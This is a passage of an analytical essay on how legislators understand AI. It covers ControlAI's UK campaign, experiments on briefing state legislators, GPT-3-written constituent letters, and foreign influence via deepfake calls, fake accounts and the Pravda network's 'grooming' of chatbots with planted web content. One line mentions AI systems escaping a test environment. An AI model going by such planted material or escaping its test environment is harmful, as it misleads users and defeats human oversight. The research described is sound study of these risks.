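Some of ControlAI's supporters signed before they had heard its briefing. ControlAI had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after meeting its staff, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Applying that rate to 160 meetings gives 78 supporters, which leaves about 47 who signed by email, before their meeting began, or in some other way. That number may be higher, since some meetings were follow-ups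 or included only politicians' staff. The briefing cannot have persuaded these supporters, who may have already known the subject, trusted a colleague, or responded to constituents.

At least some of the supporters already had experience with AI policy. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had found the gap in the government's policy during the January debate. ControlAI could ask every parliamentarian the same few factual questions before and after the briefing. It could then distinguish those who had learned something from those who already knew it and those who signed without knowing it.

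The people ControlAI met are not a representative sample of Parliament either. García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI and later wrote to others without an introduction. If interested members were more likely to accept, Parliament as a whole was probably even less familiar with AI than the 80–85% estimate suggests. But members who already knew the subject well may have declined an introductory briefing, which would bias the estimate the other way.

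### How support grew

The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to be first. Before the campaign, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, according to lgonza and the co-author. The number of supporters then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs. Members who joined after that could see that colleagues they trusted had already signed, so their signatures are weaker evidence of independent judgement than those of the first ten.

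By mid-May 2025, ControlAI had briefed 70 people, and a third of them, about 23, supported its campaign. It passed 100 supporters that December, a gain of roughly 11 a month if few people outside that group had signed by May. Andrea (2026), a member of ControlAI, reported that by then about half of the British legislators it briefed went on to support the campaign. The rate may have risen because the presentation improved, because more colleagues had signed, or because some early contacts took months to decide.

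García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the number of signatures did not keep pace. It rose by about 25, or five a month, between December and 5 May 2026, and Ahmed still put it at "more than 125" at the end of July. By then ControlAI was putting more effort into a ban, so it may have stopped seeking signatures for the older statement. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister to support a ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

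Baroness Berger, a prominent supporter, told Ahmed that July that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence while admitting that it could threaten humanity's existence. She added that nobody knew when it might arrive, which was more careful than her remark in February that it was "expected" within a couple of years. She still relied on what companies had acknowledged and did not explain how people might lose control. She also wanted Britain to invest heavily in its own AI, an aim that many opponents of a ban share.

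### Assessments and objections

lgonza and a co-author rank ControlAI among the fastest British campaigns of its kind. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. They declared this conflict of interest and published their figures for others to criticise. They compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns, including Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on EU membership.

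ControlAI and Zero Hour each recruited about 35 MPs a year, while the People's Pledge gained 87 in one year. Of the 125 supporters ControlAI gained in 16 months, 32 sat in devolved legislatures and the other 93 were almost equally divided between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs. Zero Hour won over 192 MPs in about five and a half years. ControlAI stands out for recruiting peers and devolved members, who brought its total to 94 supporters a year, about twice Zero Hour's 45. Its achievement with MPs is still notable, because it began with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar subject, whereas the People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days.

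Some parliamentarians objected that heads of AI companies exaggerate the dangers to attract investment. García Martínez answers that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give similar warnings, and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares by speaking out. This answers doubts about motives well, but sincere people can still be wrong about what AI will do or how soon.

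A more serious objection is that ControlAI presents disputed claims as settled. According to its campaign page, superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030 and no method exists to control it. García Martínez writes that nobody can develop it safely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Bengio, made more cautious claims about loss of control. That summer's incidents made escape from a test environment less hypothetical, but they did not settle whether researchers can learn to control much more capable systems.

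ControlAI's campaign page also makes its case look stronger by defining superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Such a system would threaten national security almost by definition. The usual definition concerns only ability, so whether a system that meets it would threaten anyone depends on how people build and control it. A parliamentarian with the usual definition in mind may have signed a stronger claim than they realised.

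The government also rejected the ban, saying the bill to introduce it was not the right approach. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far regulation should go and which risks it should cover. Their disagreement does not necessarily mean they understood the subject poorly.

### Briefers with other aims

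Some people brief legislators on AI without aiming to warn them about extinction. In August 2023, 28 congressional aides attended a three-day workshop at Stanford University on AI's benefits and risks, according to *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023), a notice by the law firm Akin. They included aides to Lieu and to Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, and committee staff who worked on commerce, foreign affairs and trade with China. The teachers were not asking the aides to sign anything, so an account of what the aides found hardest would be a useful check on ControlAI's. The notice covers who attended and what the workshop was for, but not what the aides misunderstood.

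Companies have less reason than campaigners to publish such accounts. A lobbyist who publicly says that MPs misunderstand AI may offend them and help rival lobbyists. Using British transparency records, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Officials do not publish a similar list for ordinary MPs, so nobody outside those meetings can compare what companies told MPs with what ControlAI told them.

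## Experiments on what information legislators respond to

A legislator who reads a briefing and then supports a bill might have supported it anyway. Legislators ask for briefings on subjects they already care about, party leaders choose whom to inform, and lobbyists approach people who are likely to agree. About half of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff later signed its statement, but nobody knows how many would have signed without a meeting. Surveys can show that informed legislators hold different views from uninformed ones, but not that the information caused the difference.

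If a researcher randomly chooses which legislators receive a briefing, the briefed and unbriefed groups will on average have the same interests, party loyalties and experience. Any later difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the briefing. A field experiment uses this method with people doing their real work. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, a dissertation on three such experiments, also noted the practical advantage that legislators readily accept information but are reluctant to admit gaps in their knowledge.

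Nearly all of these experiments took place in US state legislatures, which together have more than 7,000 members, compared with 535 in Congress. Researchers need many legislators to distinguish an effect from chance, because an email or a briefing changes few decisions.

### Emails about AI policy

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, two political scientists tested what makes state legislators look at information about AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar that December. (The survey of 129 state legislative offices described earlier was a follow-up to these emails.)

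Each office received one of six versions of the email at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with fact sheets, and two, the control, gave only the think tank's background and a link to its website. Within each pair, one email presented AI as a matter of technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

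The researchers counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff consider these results close enough to treat as equal. This surprised them, since people who work on AI policy often assume that a technical subject calls for technical expertise.

These are relative gains, so the number of additional offices that engaged depends on how many engaged with the control email. If, hypothetically, 5% did, expert information would have raised the share to 6.4% and stories to 6.7%. With about 2,400 offices in each group, stories would then have engaged about 40 more offices than the control email and only about seven more than expert information. If the control figure had been 20%, the gains would have been 5.6 and 6.8 percentage points. A campaigner deciding whether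 to write to legislators needs the absolute gain, because it determines how many emails it takes to engage one more office.

Clicks and attendance measure attention. An aide may open a fact sheet, read two lines and close it, and some email systems open links automatically to check for malware. Someone who attends a webinar has made time for the subject, but may remember little of it a month later. Schiff and Schiff write that stories "appear to help legislators get up to speed quickly", but their measures can't show this. To test it, they would have had to ask all the offices the same factual questions afterwards.

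Stories can also leave legislators with an incomplete or inaccurate understanding. A legislator who remembers Robert Williams's arrest knows that facial recognition can fail, but not how often it does. At the House hearing of June 2025, members vividly remembered Anthropic's tests of Claude but got some of the details wrong. A story can also reduce support for the policy it is meant to promote. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that advocacy messages undermined state legislators' support for childcare policies. On whether stories attract attention, Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* is consistent with the AI experiment. It describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use sent to state and federal policymakers. But the researchers chose people who had already shown interest in the subject, so the trials don't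 show how to reach a legislator who has none.

Legislators in both parties engaged with the ethics emails as much as with the competition emails. This suggests that an adviser does not need to mention China to get a legislator's attention, at least in state legislatures, although most members of Congress who talk publicly about AI have China in mind. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws. The researchers could not randomly assign staffing or past laws, so other differences between the states may explain these patterns.

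### Briefings on real bills

Zelizer's experiments come closer to measuring whether information changes decisions. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus in the lower house of an unnamed southern state. He selected 76 of the 99 members and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. For each member, he picked four of the bills at random, handed over a one-page report on each and discussed them with the member. The reports set out the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost, and Zelizer told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. All 76 agreed to meet, without knowing that he would later check their public records.

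One bill concerned students training to be military officers. The state capped the number of course credits its university scholarships would cover, and the students' military courses counted towards the cap, so their scholarships could run out before they graduated. The bill would have exempted those courses, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. A legislator who saw only the title might not have learned about the problem or the cost.

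Zelizer then looked at which members cosponsored each bill, meaning that they publicly added their names to it. Members cosponsored 8.1% of bills if they had received no briefing on them and 13.5% if they had. The increase was about two thirds in relative terms but only 5.4 percentage points in absolute terms. Zelizer told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that briefing 20 legislators added one cosponsor.

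This directly tests whether better information would have changed a decision, which is the hardest condition to meet when blaming that decision on ignorance. The briefings changed a net of about one decision in twenty. The true number may be somewhat higher, because a briefing that persuades one member to support a bill and another to drop it leaves the total the same, but most members did what they would have done anyway.

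The content of Zelizer's briefings probably mattered. He considered whether they had simply alerted members to bills they had overlooked, but in that case they should have made little difference to bills that reached a vote of the whole house, which members hear of anyway. The effect was about the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for bills that did not reach the floor (5.2).

One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefings pointed out. Among members who had not heard the briefing, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Among members who had heard it, both figures were about 16 points lower. Zelizer found it reassuring that legislators backed away from a flawed bill. But the sponsor had corrected the error after the briefings and before the vote, so members may have held back because of a fault that no longer existed. The result is suggestive at best,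 because only about 20 members heard this briefing and Zelizer singled out the bill after the experiment. Briefings on AI could run into the same problem, since a correct description of what models can do may be out of date by the time of the vote.

The briefings worked mainly on members who were already inclined to agree, so they did more to help legislators act on their existing preferences than to change them. Zelizer estimated that inclination from how often each member had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Members who had seldom done so hardly responded. At the average level of agreement, a briefing roughly doubled the cosponsorship rate, from 5.1% to 10.7%.

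Veterans' bills were also an easy case. Few politicians want to oppose veterans, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented a veterans' group, so a page of neutral facts had little competition. AI companies, by contrast, spend millions of dollars lobbying Congress. Zelizer doubted that a one-page report would move US senators on a subject as prominent as the Affordable Care Act. AI probably resembled the veterans' bills more in 2017, when few members had a position on it, than in late 2026.

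### Who supplies the information

The effect of the same facts can depend on who presents them. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a 2016 experiment in the same southern legislature. The researchers assigned 29 members to a briefing by a legislative staffer and 24 to a briefing by a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once been an intern there and knew many of the members. Both presented the same information about veterans' bills face to face.

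The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. The staffer's briefings raised support by more than ten points in the raw figures, but by chance they had covered two popular bills unusually often. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the effect at about four points. They concluded that nonpartisan staff may have more credibility than outside advocates. But the staffer was Zelizer himself, and the experiment compared him with only one advocate, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the job from the effect of the person. A stronger test would use several staffers and advocates.

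Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments with professional lobbyists for colleges and universities in a northern state. Each included about 200 legislators. The researchers randomly chose which legislators received a lobbyist's information about a given programme, mostly by email, and counted who tweeted in support of it. Again they found no effect, but hardly anyone tweeted. In one experiment nobody in either group did, so it could not have detected a small change in legislators' opinions.

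All four experiments concerned proposals that other people had already drafted, so they don't show that lobbyists lack influence. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may matter more earlier, while legislators are still drafting a bill. For briefings on bills already drafted, the results support the case for giving Congress its own technology office, since members may give more weight to a fact from their own staff than to the same fact from a company or campaign group. ControlAI could test its own influence by writing to parliamentarians in random order and comparing those it had already contacted with those still waiting.

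### Party and colleagues

Zelizer's third experiment tested group discussion among first-term members of both parties, who met regularly to discuss bills drawn at random. Before any discussion, members were less likely to support a bill from the other party than one from their own, even when both sponsors' voting records were equally similar to theirs. Discussion nearly eliminated this gap, and support rose most among members outside the sponsor's party. Private briefings had worked best on people who already agreed with the sponsor, but hearing colleagues discuss a bill seems to have reassured those who distrusted the sponsor's party.

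Nathan Lee's *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022) also found that state and local policymakers who were shown established expert findings on three policy debates moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. Lee's result is weaker evidence about what legislators will do, because it comes from a survey experiment. Answering a survey carries little political risk, whereas cosponsoring a bill can annoy donors and party leaders.

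These results, along with the equal response to the ethics emails in both parties, suggest that advisers have a good chance of getting legislators to respond on AI questions where the parties have not taken sides, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Their chances are probably lower on police use of AI or autonomous weapons, where Jacobson and colleagues found that state legislators had already divided by party in 2021. No experiment has yet compared how legislators respond to advice on the two kinds of question.

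Information also spreads from one legislator to another. In the southern legislature Zelizer studied, most members shared office suites, and their assistants sat together in a common room. When he briefed one member on a bill, that member's officemate also became more likely to cosponsor it. In his dissertation, Zelizer estimated this indirect effect at nearly 80% of the direct one. In the 2022 interview, he gave a later estimate of about 60%, or three legislators following a colleague for every five persuaded directly by a briefing.

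Members of the US Congress seem to do the same. The political scientist Christian Fong studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a session. New committee assignments usually follow an election, when much else changes too, but filling a mid-session vacancy changes little except who learns about the committee's subject. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. These pairs already voted together 73% of the time, so they had little disagreement left to resolve. Party leaders chose who filled each vacancy, so this was not a true experiment, but it is among the best evidence on national legislators.

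A few trusted members could therefore inform many others about AI. Axios reported that state legislators in the "Frontier AI Legislators" chat already share and adapt one another's bill language. The few members of Congress with technical training could inform their colleagues in a similar way. But a legislator who adopts a colleague's position may not learn the reasons for it, so a trusted member's mistake can spread as easily as accurate information.

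Researchers have begun to run experiments about AI in a national parliament. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference paper on a conjoint experiment in South Korea's National Assembly. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. Their choices show how much each feature matters to them but don't measure what they know.

### Letters from constituents who did not exist

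Legislators also learn from the letters they receive. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, could imitate such letters. Their account of the experiment, Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, lists six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education.

Students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each issue. According to Blackwood's *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023), the researchers gave GPT-3 these 12 letters as models and had it write 100 new ones for each position on each issue. They then sent 32,398 emails to more than 7,100 state legislators, about five each, with a random mix of human and AI writing. They invented the senders' names by combining common first names and surnames from official records. Before sending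 the emails, the researchers called about 30 offices to ask how much email they received, to avoid looking like spammers. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) reports that the university gave the study an extra ethics review because it deceived its subjects.

Legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's. The response rates were almost identical on gun control and health. GPT-3's rate was slightly higher on education, though the difference could be chance, and lower by up to about four percentage points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

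Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that an office found a message credible, since a busy office would be unlikely to answer one that looked robotic. This measure is rough because offices also ignored more than four fifths of the students' emails, so silence did not mean that anyone had spotted a fake, and some offices may answer everything that isn't abusive. Comparing the reply rates for AI and student emails is more informative. If offices would otherwise have treated both kinds alike, the gap of 1.9 percentage points means that they did not answer about one in nine of the AI emails they would have answered had a student written them. They may have ignored those emails because they were dull, without suspecting a machine.

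Some offices noticed something wrong with the AI emails. One email came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. The legislator agreed with its view of gun rights but replied, "Hello Rebecca, I am confused", and asked to meet in person. Some legislators later told the researchers that they looked for local details, such as a place in the district, which the AI emails often lacked. Others represented districts so small that they could spot a false constituent by the name. Kreps and Kriner expected members of Congress to find this harder because they represent far more people.

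None of these methods required any knowledge of how AI works. Offices could rely on knowing their constituents because the model made obvious mistakes, such as being inconsistent about whether the supposed writer was a man or a woman. Newer models rarely make that kind of mistake, and anyone, including a foreign government, can ask one to mention a local school or a closed bridge. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told Gothamist that a dishonest campaign could also take real names from a voter database. The 2020 reply rates show that even a weak model could get past most offices, but they do not measure how well offices would do now.

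Detection software offers limited help. Brookings mentions accuracy rates of close to 90% for tools that identify machine-written text. If 50 of an office's 1,000 emails were fake, a tool that caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine emails would flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine emails, so about two thirds of the flagged emails would be genuine. An aide who trusted the 90% figure would make the same kind of mistake as the British MPs who misread the virus test. Many real constituents also use AI to write their letters now, so even a perfect detector would not show whether the sender was real.

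Legislative offices can also use AI to write replies. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes later experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, which found that AI could increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. If a model drafts the replies, getting one no longer shows that anyone in the office judged the message credible. A repeat of the 2020 experiment would need another measure, such as whether the legislator agreed to a phone call.

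### Twenty thousand comments in California

Earlier campaigns to fake public opinion were easier to catch because they reused the same text, whereas a language model can write a different message for every name. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of all the comments.

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution authority voted 7 to 5 against a plan to charge fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The authority is a regulator, though some of its board members are elected politicians. It had received more than 20,000 comments against the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises its use of AI, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report. Agenda items usually attract only a handful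 of comments.

The headline claims more than the evidence supports, and *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) does the same by calling the comments AI-generated. The newspaper reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region, so 20,000 messages would need only about 4% of them to respond. Real people may have approved letters that AI helped to write. But when the authority's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages, so someone had apparently used their names without permission. Five replies are far too few to estimate how often this happened, especially since people who discover a misuse of their name may be more likely to answer. Planning Magazine later wrote more cautiously that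 an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails.

Insiders told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. The board also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, the campaign's organiser said almost 40 local governments were among the opponents, and many residents worried about the cost. The margin was two votes, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie, but nobody has shown that the emails changed any member's vote.

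State Senator Christopher Cabaldon responded with a bill that would exclude AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in California's public records and open meetings laws. This would help against comments that an AI agent submits in its own name. But the disputed comments carried people's names, so the authority would still have had to find out whether the people named had agreed to send them. It could have phoned several hundred of those people, chosen at random, before the vote.

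## Foreign political influence through AI and how legislators responded

A foreign state can use AI to influence another country's politics in four main ways. Its agents can impersonate an official on a call, run many fake accounts whose messages are written by a language model, or fill the web with material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Companies that answer to the state can also build AI models that people abroad adopt. A defence against one of these methods may be useless against another. For example, a call to the foreign ministry can expose an impostor but won't show whether a chatbot is slanted. Legislators therefore need to know which method they are facing, and they have sometimes misidentified it.

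### Impersonating officials

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. To impersonate an official on a live video call, an impostor uses one program to replace their face with the official's, matching each movement, and another to convert their voice. The impostor still needs a believable email address, a reason for the meeting and enough knowledge to keep the conversation going.

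In spring 2021, members of parliament from Britain, the Netherlands and the three Baltic states discovered that they had arranged video calls with an impostor posing as Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the imprisoned Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Rihards Kols, who chaired the Latvian parliament's foreign affairs committee, published pictures of Volkov and the impostor on 22 April, and Volkov reposted them with the comment "Welcome to the deep-fake era." The next day, Kols and the chairs of the Lithuanian and Estonian committees issued a statement blaming "manipulated and artificial intelligence (AI) generated media". Volkov told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the Kremlin was probably responsible, according to DutchNews' *Navalny aide urges politicians to wise up to Kremlin’s use of deepfakes* (2021).

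The impostor had probably used no AI. Two Russian pranksters, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, said that Stolyarov had played Volkov using make-up and deliberately obscure camera angles, according to The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters*. Stolyarov also told The Guardian that he had used no filter, according to Current Time's *Deepfaking The Russian Opposition*. The pair said they had emailed their targets from fake addresses and chosen Volkov partly because few Western politicians had met him. They enjoy making politicians look foolish, so their word alone is not enough, but some evidence supports their account. They showed The Verge some of the emails, Stolyarov does look like Volkov, and they had already fooled Boris Johnson and Senator Lindsey Graham by telephone.

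OECD's *European Politicians Deceived by Deepfake Impersonating Navalny's Chief of Staff* (2021), an entry with an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, still wrongly attributes the calls to a deepfake.

Ignorance explains the politicians' decision to take the calls better than it explains the three chairs' later statement. The politicians took the calls because they believed they would be speaking to Volkov, and would presumably have refused if they had known better, so all three conditions for blaming a decision on ignorance hold. But they were ignorant of the caller's identity, which no course on AI would have taught them. The three chairs did hold a false belief about AI when they issued their statement. However, they also described the calls as "targeted attacks on the Kremlin's critics", and they would probably have said the same about calls from a man in make-up, so their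 mistake changed the wording more than the response. The Verge also pointed out that being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing than being fooled by a prankster with convincing emails.

Mistaking Stolyarov's real face for a deepfake would have mattered more if parliaments had responded by buying deepfake detectors, because even a perfect detector would not have flagged it.

AI was probably used in a September 2024 video call to Ben Cardin, the Democrat who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee. His office had received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, who had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month. Cardin knew Kuleba from past meetings, and on Zoom the caller looked and sounded the same as before, according to a Senate security notice quoted in Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator* (2024).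 The caller then asked sensitive questions, such as whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, where officials told him it was a deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*. A Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2024) said only that it was "probably" one. The questions would have suited Russia, but the early reports named no culprit, so even the call's foreign origin is an inference.

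All three conditions hold for Cardin's decision to talk, as they do for the European politicians. Cardin spoke to the caller believing it was Kuleba, and hung up when he realised it was not. Bloomberg Government's *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (2024) quotes him as saying that this became clear "immediately", although the call lasted long enough for the missile question. The questions seem to have exposed the caller, while the picture remained convincing. Someone who knew a great deal about image generation but had never met Kuleba might have talked for longer.

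Senate security officials warned members and aides that similar attempts could follow, especially before the November elections. The easiest protection is to call the official back on a number the office already has. This works against both deepfakes and make-up, without anyone having to tell which the caller is using.

### Fake accounts and mass-produced messages

Kreps and Kriner showed in 2020 that it takes little effort to have a language model write to legislators as invented constituents. A foreign state can do the same, and can also post to the public. Awkward phrasing used to expose many foreign accounts, but a language model writes fluently in most major languages, as Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) notes. It can also give each account its own opinions and style. OpenAI has blocked accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar that used ChatGPT to write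 material for influence campaigns, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

The most detailed evidence of a company offering AI-based political influence as a service comes from internal documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese firm. Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson described the documents in August 2025. According to The Record, GoLaxy's method was to collect millions of pieces of data from social media, build psychological profiles and use generative AI to write messages aimed at each person's weak spots. The firm had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, more than a fifth of the total, and of over 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders. The Record describes all 117 as Republicans, while other accounts mention no party.

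A company can hold a file on a legislator without trying to influence them. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the researchers wrote that GoLaxy's active operations seemed to be confined to the Indo-Pacific. GoLaxy's material on Taiwan was much richer, including maps of government institutions with their political leanings and GPS coordinates, and profiles of more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the firm had run influence campaigns in Taiwan and Hong Kong. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in either place, and Axios could not verify the documents at the time. Vanderbilt has since published them as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so other researchers can now examine them.

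It is also uncertain how much a psychological profile helps make a message more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting findings. In one study, messages tailored to people's psychology were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, but tailoring added little in a set of much larger experiments. A profile may be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for deciding what to write.

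If GoLaxy compiled its files on the 117 members from social media, as The Record describes, no member could have stayed out of them by understanding language models better. But an office that knows about the profiles has a reason to be wary of a stranger whose messages match a member's interests unusually well.

In January 2025, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee opened an inquiry that examined fake accounts. One witness described a network active on the social media platform X in both the United States and Britain as "likely controlled by Russia, by our estimation", according to the House of Commons transcript. In March 2026 the committee recommended more funding, a central body to counter disinformation, and rules requiring social media companies to disclose how their algorithms work, according to a summary of its *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026). Disclosure would help outsiders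 see whether a platform was promoting a network's posts. To identify who runs the accounts, investigators would also need data that only the platform holds, such as login locations.

These recommendations would make sense even if language models did not exist, because states ran fake accounts long before ChatGPT. They are therefore unlikely to stem from a mistaken belief about AI.

### Planting material for chatbots to repeat

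Planted material can reach a chatbot in two ways. Developers may collect it from the web with their other training data, so that it slightly alters what the model learns. Or the chatbot may find the planted page while searching the web to answer a user's question, and repeat its contents. Researchers call deliberate attempts to cause either of these "grooming" the model.

The best-known suspect is the "Pravda" network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024 as a system of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a European language model. The sites mostly copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which tracks disinformation, warned that they seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.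 The next month NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The finding was widely covered, including in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

The British committee also heard about this from a witness, who said that hostile states were "grooming large language models" and cited the 3.6 million articles. The witness used the word "surmise" when explaining the articles' purpose, so an attentive MP could have noticed that the stated purpose was a guess, unlike the network's size, which was a finding.

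Later tests found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often. On 22 April 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims, several times each, from Manchester and Bern. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, or 8%, but relied on it to support a false claim in only four. NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and according to the paper it had counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation.

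Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about obscure claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a web search finds mainly poor ones. If training on millions of articles had changed the models themselves, the citations should have appeared in answers to broader questions too.

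But even if this explanation is correct, the network's operators may still have intended to influence chatbots. An invented story about a laboratory creates its own data void, because reliable outlets seldom report on things that did not happen. A state can exploit this by publishing many obscure lies and waiting for someone to ask a chatbot about one of them. The study is good evidence that few users will see such material, but weaker evidence that nobody planted it for chatbots to find.

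Greene and Shapiro tested five models on a far larger scale in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), collecting nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions, according to their *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question was based on one, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

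In a study published in July 2026, Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five AI models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA. In one example, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and used the foundation as its source.

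The figures of one in three, one in six, one in ten and one in twenty can all be correct, because each is a share of the answers to a different set of questions. None of them estimates how often real users see propaganda, which depends mainly on what people ask. A legislator who hears only NewsGuard's figure could easily think that a third of what chatbots say about Ukraine is Russian propaganda.

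Russia's plans to manipulate AI are better documented than their results. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. They contain plans for websites that would influence search engines and chatbots, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). A project aimed at Germany was to have about 200,000 pages. For Armenia, the agency planned an imitation of Wikipedia with misleading entries on politicians, including the prime minister. At least three sites of this kind went online before their hosting company blocked them.

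The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Even if an internet provider blocks a page, a chatbot may still be able to fetch and summarise it. The developers of TildeOpen removed sanctioned sites and the Pravda network from their training data, but anyone who connects the model to a search engine has to filter the search results as well.

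The case against the British MPs is not strong under the three-part test here either. If they took the warning about grooming at face value, they probably overestimated how often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims. But they called for more funding and a central body because of many kinds of interference, so correcting that one belief would hardly have changed their position. Rules on social media algorithms do not cover a chatbot's choice of sources, so MPs who wanted to address that would need a separate measure, such as a right for independent researchers to test chatbots regularly. The Foreign Affairs Committee did question the appropriate minister about the subject on 14 April 2026, when it heard from Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety.

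### Models made abroad

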